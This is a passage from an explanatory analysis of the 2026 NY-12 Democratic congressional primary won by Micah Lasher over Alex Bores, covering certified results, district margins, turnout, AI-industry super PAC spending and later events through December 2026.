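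Lasher's lead over Bores hardly changed after election night. He was ahead by 4,284 votes in NY1's 11:50 p.m. count, which Saltonstall and Seltz (2026) published in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*, and by 4,303 when the city's Board of Elections certified the result in July. Between the two counts, Lasher gained 1,834 votes and Bores gained 1,815.

| Candidate | Certified votes | Share |
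|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Laura Dunn | 1,477 | 1.4% |
| Patrick Timmins | 330 | 0.3% |
| Christopher Diep | 214 | 0.2% |

Another 166 votes, presumably write-ins, bring the total to 107,890, about a fifth more than in the 2022 primary between Nadler and Maloney.

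Conway had raised more money by the end of March than anyone else in the race but finished fifth. Schwalbe, who had raised about an eighth as much, beat him by 1,231 votes.

### Where Lasher's margin came from

The certified returns list the vote by Assembly district (AD), the area that elects one State Assembly member. Voters in eight of these districts cast ballots in the primary. The table gives the margin between Lasher and Bores in the two West Side districts that decided the race, in Bores's home district, and in the other five combined.

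| Assembly district | Neighborhoods | Ahead | Margin in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 67 | Upper West Side, Hell's Kitchen | Lasher | 3,495 |
| AD 69 (Lasher's) | Northern Upper West Side, Morningside Heights | Lasher | 2,798 |
| AD 73 (Bores's) | Upper East Side, Midtown East | Bores | 392 |
| Other five combined | Includes Yorkville, Kips Bay, Stuyvesant Town and Chelsea | Bores | 1,598 |
| All of NY-12 | | Lasher | 4,303 |

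Lasher led by 6,293 votes across the two West Side districts, ADs 67 and 69, and trailed Bores by 1,990 across the other six, for a winning margin of 4,303. To win, Bores would have needed to more than triple his lead in those six districts or do much better on the West Side.

Lasher would still have won if Bores had erased his lead in only one of the two West Side districts. His margin would have been 808 votes with a tie in AD 67, or 1,505 with a tie in AD 69.

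Lasher won his home district, AD 69, by 2,798 votes, about seven times Bores's lead in his own, AD 73. Bores's smaller lead at home did not by itself cost him the election. If he had carried AD 73 by as much as Lasher carried AD 69, he would have gained 2,406 votes on Lasher and still lost by 1,897.

Lasher's lead in his home district, AD 69, is more impressive than it looks, because Democrats in the part of the district north of NY-12 voted in the 13th District's primary instead. This may also help explain why his lead was bigger in AD 67, which had the most votes of any Assembly district in the race.

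Voters in AD 69 had another reason to turn out, since they were also choosing Lasher's successor in the Assembly. Eli Northrup, whom Lasher had beaten for the seat in 2024, led Stephanie Ruskay by 15,144 votes to 9,893 in the election-night count. Those 25,037 votes are nearly 80% more than the district cast in the 2024 Assembly primary. Both contests were on the same ballot for most of the district, so it's impossible to tell from the totals which one brought people to the polls.

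Northrup's win also makes it harder to describe the area as loyal to the party establishment. He took about 60% of the vote, with the backing of Mayor Mamdani, Bernie Sanders and the left-wing Working Families Party. Many people must have voted for both Northrup and Lasher, unless the congressional boundary separated the two men's supporters almost completely.

### Hell's Kitchen and other exceptions

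The West Side's vote was divided. Bores won most of Hell's Kitchen, south of the Upper West Side, according to a Gothamist article that drew on returns from election districts, which in Manhattan cover only a few blocks each (Hong, Wuthmann and Bergin, 2026, *Voter data shows lower turnout, but pockets of engagement boosted insurgent candidates*).

Lasher had his largest lead, 3,495 votes, in Assembly District 67, which includes Hell's Kitchen. He probably led by more than that among the district's Upper West Side voters, and Bores probably outpolled him farther south.

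Lasher won 45.9% of the certified vote in AD 67, one of his best districts. Hong and colleagues put his share there at 40%, which would make the district look average for him. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because late ballots are unlikely to account for the difference. With 94.21% of scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.04% across NY-12, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler*, and his certified share was within 0.2 points of that. A six-point jump in one Assembly district would be very odd when the overall result changed so little.

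John Mollenkopf, a political scientist at the City University of New York, told Gothamist that Hell's Kitchen, Chelsea and Hudson Yards were "Google land", full of young tech workers. He contrasted them with the blocks along Riverside Park on the Upper West Side, home, he said, to professors and intellectuals. Election returns do not record voters' jobs, but they do suggest that a north-south divide fits parts of the map better than the familiar east-west one.

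Michael Lange, who writes a newsletter on New York elections, described a similar geographic split the day before the primary. In *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races*, he wrote that if Bores won in an upset, it would be because of votes from south of Central Park. He named Stuyvesant Town, Kips Bay, Murray Hill and Hell's Kitchen, where more residents are young and rent. He doubted that these areas had enough votes to overcome Lasher's support north of 59th Street.

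That was a good forecast of the outcome. Bores did win most of Hell's Kitchen, and he did lead outside the two big West Side districts, but by far too little. Lange had also listed three developments that could help Bores, and thought he needed two of them:

- higher turnout among young professionals
- a surge on the Upper East Side big enough to cancel the West Side's advantage
- real inroads on the West Side itself

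Hell's Kitchen counts as an inroad for Bores, although Lasher was stronger elsewhere on the West Side. Bores won his own Assembly district by only 392 votes, so any surge on the Upper East Side was clearly smaller than he needed.

Lange predicted the vote shares less accurately than the geography. He forecast 45% for Lasher, 37% for Bores, 10% for Schlossberg and 7% for Conway, an eight-point margin that was twice the actual one. He overestimated both leaders partly because he left almost nothing for Schwalbe, who won 7.2%. He expected Lasher to take 54.9% of the votes cast for the two leaders, and Lasher took 52.7%.

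Before any votes were counted, Lange also wrote that he expected Bores to carry Yorkville and the wealthy blocks between Fifth and Park Avenues. Walsh (2026), in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, quoted this forecast the day after the primary as good news for Bores, but it isn't evidence of how those neighborhoods voted.

### Turnout, early voting and age

Hong and colleagues put turnout in NY-12 at 19%, about 13 points lower than in the 2025 mayoral primary. That rate is hard to reconcile with the certified count of 107,890 votes, which is roughly a third of the district's 322,000 or so active Democratic voters. A 19% rate would require about 568,000 eligible voters, so Hong and colleagues may have counted a broader group, such as everyone registered to vote.

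The comparison with 2025 is probably more reliable, because an overly broad group would lower the rate in both years. The rate fell from 32% to 19%, so about six people voted in 2026 for every ten in 2025. Lange found that the early vote fell by the same proportion, to 60% of its 2025 size. Citywide, fewer than half as many people voted as in 2025, so turnout fell less in NY-12 than in the city as a whole. Voters in NY-12 cast about a fifth of all the votes in the city's June primary.

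Early voting ran from June 13 to June 21 (Chelsea News, *Early Voting Starts June 13 in Tense CD 12 Congressional Race*, 2026). Lange counted 38,340 early ballots in NY-12, more than in any other district. Early ballots made up about 36% of the district's final vote, compared with the 32% that Hong and colleagues reported for the city.

The median age of early voters was 63. Nearly half were over 65, an age group that makes up only about 29% of the district's active Democrats, and barely a third were under 50. They were not unusually old for a House primary in the district, where people aged 50 and over had cast 72–74% of the ballots in recent contests. They may have been slightly younger than those earlier voters, and Lange noticed that they got younger as the week went on.

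The Upper West Side cast 39% of the early ballots and the Upper East Side 29%, although the two neighborhoods had cast almost the same number in the 2025 mayoral primary. Turnout at the early-voting sites in Assembly District 69 was 70–87% of what it had been a year earlier.

Walsh cited Lange's figures to argue that the early vote had given Lasher a lead that Bores could barely have overcome on primary day. The figures do not quite support that. A ten-point gap in 38,340 ballots is about 3,800 ballots, and many of those went to Bores or another candidate. If Lasher beat Bores by 20 points among those extra voters, they added fewer than 800 votes to his margin. The West Side's higher turnout helped Lasher, but he also needed to win the neighborhood by a wide margin.

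Most of the votes, about 69,500, came in on primary day or by mail. But on the rainy morning of June 23, West Side Rag found more volunteers than voters at most of the Upper West Side polling places it visited.

Most of the drop in turnout since 2025 was among younger people. Across the city's four most competitive House districts, voters younger than 34 turned out at less than half their 2025 rate, according to Hong and colleagues. In NY-12, turnout fell by less than five percentage points among voters over 75 and by about 13 in the district as a whole.

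Unlike in NY-12, young voters turned out at a higher rate than older ones in the House primary in the 7th District, in Brooklyn and Queens. About 18% of voters aged 25 to 34 cast ballots there, compared with less than 14% of those over 45, and the younger group helped Claire Valdez win. Mollenkopf credited the canvassing and turnout operation run by Mamdani and the Democratic Socialists of America, which had no candidate in NY-12.

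An older electorate probably helped Lasher, who had led among voters over 50 in AARP's June poll. But the turnout records don't show which candidate people chose, and the election-district returns give the votes on each block without the voters' ages. Bores's success in Hell's Kitchen is consistent with younger Democrats preferring him, but he may have won older voters there too.

### The votes that went to neither leader

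Lasher and Bores together won 79,577 votes, and the remaining 28,313, or 26% of the total, went to others. Schlossberg, Schwalbe and Conway each won more votes than Lasher's 4,303-vote margin over Bores, which raises the question of whether Bores lost because the field was divided.

If all 28,313 of these voters had been forced to choose between Lasher and Bores, Bores would have needed 16,308 of their votes, or 57.6%, to erase his 4,303-vote deficit and tie Lasher at 53,945 each. An even split would have left the margin unchanged and given Lasher 52% of the total.

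Bores could have reached 57.6% only if these voters had liked him more than other Democrats did. He won 47.3% of the votes cast for the two leaders. If only Schlossberg's supporters had switched, Bores would have needed about 68% of them to tie.

In practice, some people would have refused to choose. Under ranked-choice voting, a ballot drops out of the count once officials have eliminated every candidate the voter ranked. The fewer ballots that transfer, the larger the share Bores needs:

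| Share of the 28,313 votes that transfer | Votes transferred | Share Bores needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28,313 | 57.6% |
| Three-quarters | About 21,200 | 60.1% |
| Half | About 14,200 | 65.2% |
| 15.2% | 4,303 | 100% |

If fewer than 4,303 ballots had transferred, Bores could not have caught up at all.

With these first choices, the last round of a ranked-choice count would have been between Lasher and Bores. Even with every vote cast for the remaining candidates, Schlossberg would have had 28,313 votes to Bores's 37,637. The results can't predict who would have won a ranked-choice election, because the ballots recorded no second choices. Some Schlossberg voters may have preferred Bores because they wanted someone new, while others may have preferred Lasher for his experience or his support from Nadler.

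Ranked choice might also have changed voters' first choices. Some of the 79,577 people who voted for Lasher or Bores probably preferred a trailing candidate, and with ranked choice they could have put Schlossberg, Schwalbe or Conway first without wasting their votes. Lasher and Bores would then have started with fewer votes, and the margin between them might have been larger or smaller than 4,303.

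The candidates would also have had reason to campaign differently under ranked-choice voting. Mamdani and Lander endorsed each other in the 2025 mayoral primary because each hoped to be the second choice of the other's supporters. Lasher and Bores had no such reason to court their rivals' voters. They might have been more careful about attacking Schlossberg and Conway if they had needed those candidates' supporters to rank them second.

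## Explanations of the result, and events to December 2026

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. With a margin that small, several things could each have decided the race, so the people who credit Nadler, Bloomberg, the West Side's political clubs or the AI industry may all be partly right.

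### The speeches on primary night

Bores conceded at 10:13 p.m. at a hotel near Gramercy Park. When someone in the back began to boo Lasher's name, Bores stopped it with a laugh and called Lasher a dedicated public servant, according to West Side Spirit. He was much harsher about the AI industry. NOTUS reported that he told the crowd, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," and then accused some of the world's most powerful people of trying to make an example of him. The first remark was odd for a candidate with a 43-point AI plan, but Leading the Future had singled him out.

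Lasher spoke soon afterward at a restaurant on the Upper West Side, with Nadler and Hochul beside him. He said he wanted to "revamp and recharge" the Democratic Party in Washington and turn it into a proper opposition to Trump. He talked about Nadler for much of the speech, and said Nadler had taught him about vision, compassion and "how to canvass voters outside Zabar's", a famous grocery store in the neighborhood.

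Lasher then told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. The promise was easy to make because, as Rogelberg noted, no AI company had spent heavily to elect him.

### West Side organizing and older voters

Walsh, writing in The Nation the next day, credited Lasher's win to the Upper West Side's "liberal/progressive political machine". By this Walsh meant the neighborhood's Democratic clubs, the apartment buildings and housing projects that host political meetings in their basements, and the diners where residents run into their elected officials. Organizers call this relational organizing because it relies on people voters already know. Walsh thought the machine had taken at least 60 years to build, and that Lasher seemed to have known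 most of the neighborhood's voters since childhood.

Walsh built on Michael Lange, who had written the day before the primary that NY-12 was "a test of the endurance of local institutions" as politics became more national. Lange's figures showed that early voters were older and heavily from the West Side, and Walsh concluded from them that the race was "a story of organizing".

But the figures show only who voted early, and organizing is just one possible reason they did. Older, well-educated Manhattan Democrats vote in most elections, whether or not a club member visits them. The West Side's larger early vote also gained Lasher only a few hundred votes, which mattered less than how strongly the area favored him.

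The clubs may well have helped with that too, but Lasher's work as an Assembly member there may also have helped. Bores had his own canvassers from the unions. Voters in Lasher's home district chose Eli Northrup, Mayor Mamdani's candidate, for the Assembly on the same day, so they did not follow the party establishment in every race. Walsh, who lives in the neighborhood and was pleased with the result, makes its politics sound more unified than they were.

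The age of the electorate is a better-supported explanation. Lasher led clearly among older voters in AARP's June poll, and turnout had fallen most among young voters since the 2025 mayoral race. If younger Democrats preferred Bores, as the returns from Hell's Kitchen suggest, he needed many more of them to vote.

### Nadler's backing and the case for experience

City & State described Lasher as Nadler's chosen successor and said he had kept the seat for the West Side. Nadler was popular in the district and campaigned for Lasher until the final weekend, so his support very likely brought in votes.

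But candidates endorsed by established Democrats lost other primaries in the city that night. Nydia Velázquez was also retiring, and her preferred successor in the 7th District, Antonio Reynoso, lost to Claire Valdez, according to NPR's Elena Moore. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries backed two incumbents, Adriano Espaillat and Dan Goldman, and both lost. Mamdani had endorsed all three winners but nobody in NY-12, so Nadler did not have to compete with him for influence over voters. That may be one of the main reasons Nadler's endorsement counted for more than Velázquez's.

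The effect of Hochul's endorsement is harder to isolate because it came in April, a month after Bloomberg's, and no public polls measured the race just before and just after it. On primary night she vouched for Lasher as an adviser, joking that he had once brought her 220 policy ideas.

Lasher's allies credited his experience. Mark Levine, the city comptroller, told the crowd that voters had shown experience still mattered in Democratic politics. "It's great to have a nerd win," said City Council member Gale Brewer. Experience may help explain why Lasher beat Schlossberg, who had never held elected office and had led some early polls. It explains less well why he beat Bores, who had served two years longer in the Assembly. The preference for experience also wasn't citywide. In the 13th District, Darializa Avila Chevalier, a 32-year-old organizer, defeated Espaillat, who had served five terms.

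The Democratic National Committee (DNC) gave an even broader explanation in a statement posted about 40 minutes after the Associated Press called the race. The DNC (2026) said voters across the city had turned out for "candidates like Lasher" who focused on lowering costs and protecting health care. That description would fit almost any Democrat running in 2026, including most of the seven Lasher beat.

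Jewish Insider called the candidates' views on Israel a key focus of the race. Lasher's ties to Jewish voters surely helped him, but he and Bores had nearly the same position on Israel. The issue might have hurt Schlossberg, who wanted to block sales of offensive weapons to Israel, but Mamdani and Brad Lander, both sharp critics of Israel's government, had done well in the district in the 2025 mayoral primary.

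### Bloomberg's money and the attacks on Bores

City & State named Bloomberg and OpenAI among the night's winners, alongside Lasher and the West Side. Politico, as quoted by Walsh, wrote that "Big Tech won the race". Walsh found this bizarre because Lasher "was never the candidate of Big Tech", and because AI money had paid for ads on both sides.

Outside spending was close to even, so Bores did not lose because Lasher's side vastly outspent his. Bloomberg's super PAC spent up to $10 million for Lasher, and Leading the Future's affiliate spent $8.2 million against Bores, for a total of about $18 million in Lasher's favor. Groups funded by people and companies in the AI and crypto industries, along with their allies, spent about $19 million for Bores.

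Bloomberg's contribution was probably the more useful part of the $18 million. Leading the Future's ads could give voters reasons to reject Bores, but with eight candidates running, those voters would not necessarily choose Lasher. Bloomberg's super PAC could tell them about Lasher directly. Without it, Lasher would have had about $2 million and some well-known supporters against a rival with $19 million in outside support. Walsh, who otherwise emphasized organizing, also thought the money had helped Lasher "fight off Bores".

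Bores could still have lost because of the attack ads. They needed to move only 2% of voters from him to Lasher, and millions of dollars of advertising about Palantir and super PACs might have done that. But Leading the Future's involvement also brought Bores publicity and donors, and some of his supporters thought it had helped him overall.

### The argument that the attacks helped Bores

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and argued that the backlash against the group had brought him so close to winning. Just before the vote, a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the largest spender for Bores, said in The New Republic's *Inside the Massive AI Spending War in New York's Primary* that the contest had narrowed to the RAISE Act's author and a co-sponsor,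 and that this proved the attacks had "backfired".

Calvin did not cite a poll for the single-digit figure in the Axios article. The closest available evidence is the three private polls taken around early March, when the attacks were already well under way. Bores had 11% in two of them and 20% in Public First's. It is therefore plausible that he started in the single digits, especially if the two lower polls were right, but nobody has published evidence that confirms it.

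It is also hard to know how much of Bores's rise came from the backlash, because Lasher gained more without any AI group attacking him and giving him something to fight back against. Between Leading the Future's March poll and the primary, Bores gained 24 points and Lasher gained 33. Measured from Public First's poll, Bores gained 15 and Lasher 20. Both could pick up votes from undecided voters and from Schlossberg, who had 18% to 25% in those polls but finished with 10.9%.

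The comparison is somewhat unfair to Calvin, because Lasher had Bloomberg's money. The stronger part of the argument is that the attacks prompted donors to defend Bores, and that these donors spent more than twice as much as his attackers. If Leading the Future had ignored him, he would probably have faced Bloomberg's $10 million with far less help. The attacks probably did him more good than harm, but the backlash does not explain his whole climb, because he also had a real legislative record and support from the teachers' union and District Council 37.

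Bores took a similar view of the backlash but still blamed the people behind the attacks. In a written statement that Moore quoted, he said "a handful of oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to frighten other politicians but had instead "learned just how ready people are to push back". Leading the Future had threatened to spend roughly that much, but the actual total was lower.

A month later, Bores discussed the campaign with two law scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026). They talked about what voters had told him about AI and how the millions of dollars had changed the race.

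### How much voters cared about AI

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, offered a simpler explanation. "I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters," he told Rogelberg. Rogelberg supported this with a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor. In the survey, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

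Kovacevich's trade group has an interest in persuading Democrats that regulating AI wins few votes. But Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores who had the opposite interest, had expected the same difficulty. She said it would take "a lot of work to make this a salient issue" in the district, according to AIChief, a website that summarized her interview with The Verge.

The Blue Rose survey may understate how much AI mattered in Manhattan, because it covered voters nationally and few of them had seen anything like $27 million in messages about one candidate and AI. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and The New Republic cited a June 2025 poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. But people can hold those views and still choose a representative because of Trump, rent or Israel.

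A Democrat who cared a great deal about AI did not have to vote for Bores, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers. The primary was therefore a poor test of Democratic opinion on AI, although NOTUS reported that many people were treating it as one. A clearer test came in November, when voters in several parts of the country rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

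### How the AI networks responded

Before the polls closed, a spokesperson for Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war and put $21 million into five "dark-money" super PACs for Bores. In NY-12, the dates contradict the claim about who started it, since Leading the Future announced its plans against Bores before any known donation to a super PAC supporting him. "Dark money" was a fair description of Public First Action, which can keep its donors secret, but not of Chris Larsen and Daniel Ziegler, who gave under their own names.

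A better version of the complaint comes from Kovacevich, who told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. By that account, Anthropic started the wider political fight by lobbying, and Leading the Future brought it to Manhattan.

Leading the Future's response to the result was restrained. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. He may be right, but the group had little to celebrate either way, because Lasher had co-sponsored the law it objected to and had just told the AI companies not to expect any favors. NOTUS still counted the race among the network's first victories in a competitive election.

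Brad Carson of Public First, which was on the losing side, called the result a "tactical defeat" and hoped it would build support for the group's agenda. The Information called the outcome a "Pyrrhic victory" for Leading the Future because the fight had turned a local race into national news about AI. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told the publication that a position on AI was now "a litmus test" for candidates. Kovacevich thought Public First had missed what it wanted most, the chance to say it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation.

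Much of this argument is about how the result will affect other politicians. Cass had accused Leading the Future of trying to show every member of Congress that regulating AI would end in "complete political destruction". The New Republic reported after the primary that some people feared this had worked. The early examples do not support that fear, though candidates who decided to keep quiet about AI would be much harder to identify. Within a week of the primary, Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed that the public elect or appoint most of the board members at leading AI companies, a far more radical idea than anything in the RAISE Act. Asked about retaliation, he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?" He won his primary in August. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency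 bill, won his race for the State Senate on the same day Bores lost.

NY-12 remained the AI industry's biggest election fight of the year through the midterms. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, with more than a third going to this primary. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left. In November, its largest expenditure on a competitive general election, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

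Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, including Public First's own. Republicans did badly overall, which probably explains more of those defeats than voters' feelings about AI do.

### The general election

Lasher won the general election on November 3 with about 77% of the vote to about 20% for the Republican, Caroline Shinkle. That was close to Nadler's result two years earlier. *UWS Election Results* (Saltonstall, 2026) reported the victory alongside Hochul's reelection as governor.

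Lander, Valdez and Avila Chevalier won their seats the same night, according to Campbell's *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (2026). Lasher will therefore enter the House with three new colleagues from the city who owe much more to Mamdani than he does and are more critical of Israel.

Lasher's stated priorities were mostly about Trump and the Democratic Party. On primary night he told West Side Spirit that Democrats needed "a battle plan" for holding the House majority, particularly for oversight and investigations, and a legislative agenda that people could believe in. In September, he wrote about Nadler's lasting influence on New York and the country in *Jerry Nadler set an example for all studious Manhattan politicians* (Lasher, 2026).

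### Lasher and AI after the primary

Lasher and Bores agreed on the RAISE Act, and both wanted more regulation than Leading the Future did, but their AI plans differed. Lasher had not proposed Bores's independent safety tests for the most advanced models or his dividend paid for by taxing large AI companies, and he was stricter than Bores on data centers. Rogelberg wrote in Fortune that Lasher had "pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as the man he beat", but Lasher's promise to ignore two companies did not commit him to Bores's plan. Stan's statement that Lasher "also campaigned on AI safety" is generous too, since Lasher's platform page had no section on AI in April.

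Lasher does not appear to have made any public statement about AI between primary night and early December, or to have taken a position on the frontier AI bills then before Congress.

Three major proposals existed by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, a power that New York's negotiators had removed from the RAISE Act. None would override stronger state laws, so Lasher could support any of them without undoing the law he had co-sponsored. His choice among them would still reveal a good deal about his views on AI regulation. Schiff's bill, for instance, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which goes well beyond the reports that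 New York requires.

Other Democrats were already pressing for AI rules. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills and won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in November, called for "very strong action" in the new Congress (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

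Wiener and Bores had both made AI central to their careers, but Lasher never had. A representative-elect also cannot sponsor or vote on bills, so Lasher had no formal reason to take a position yet. His term begins on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.
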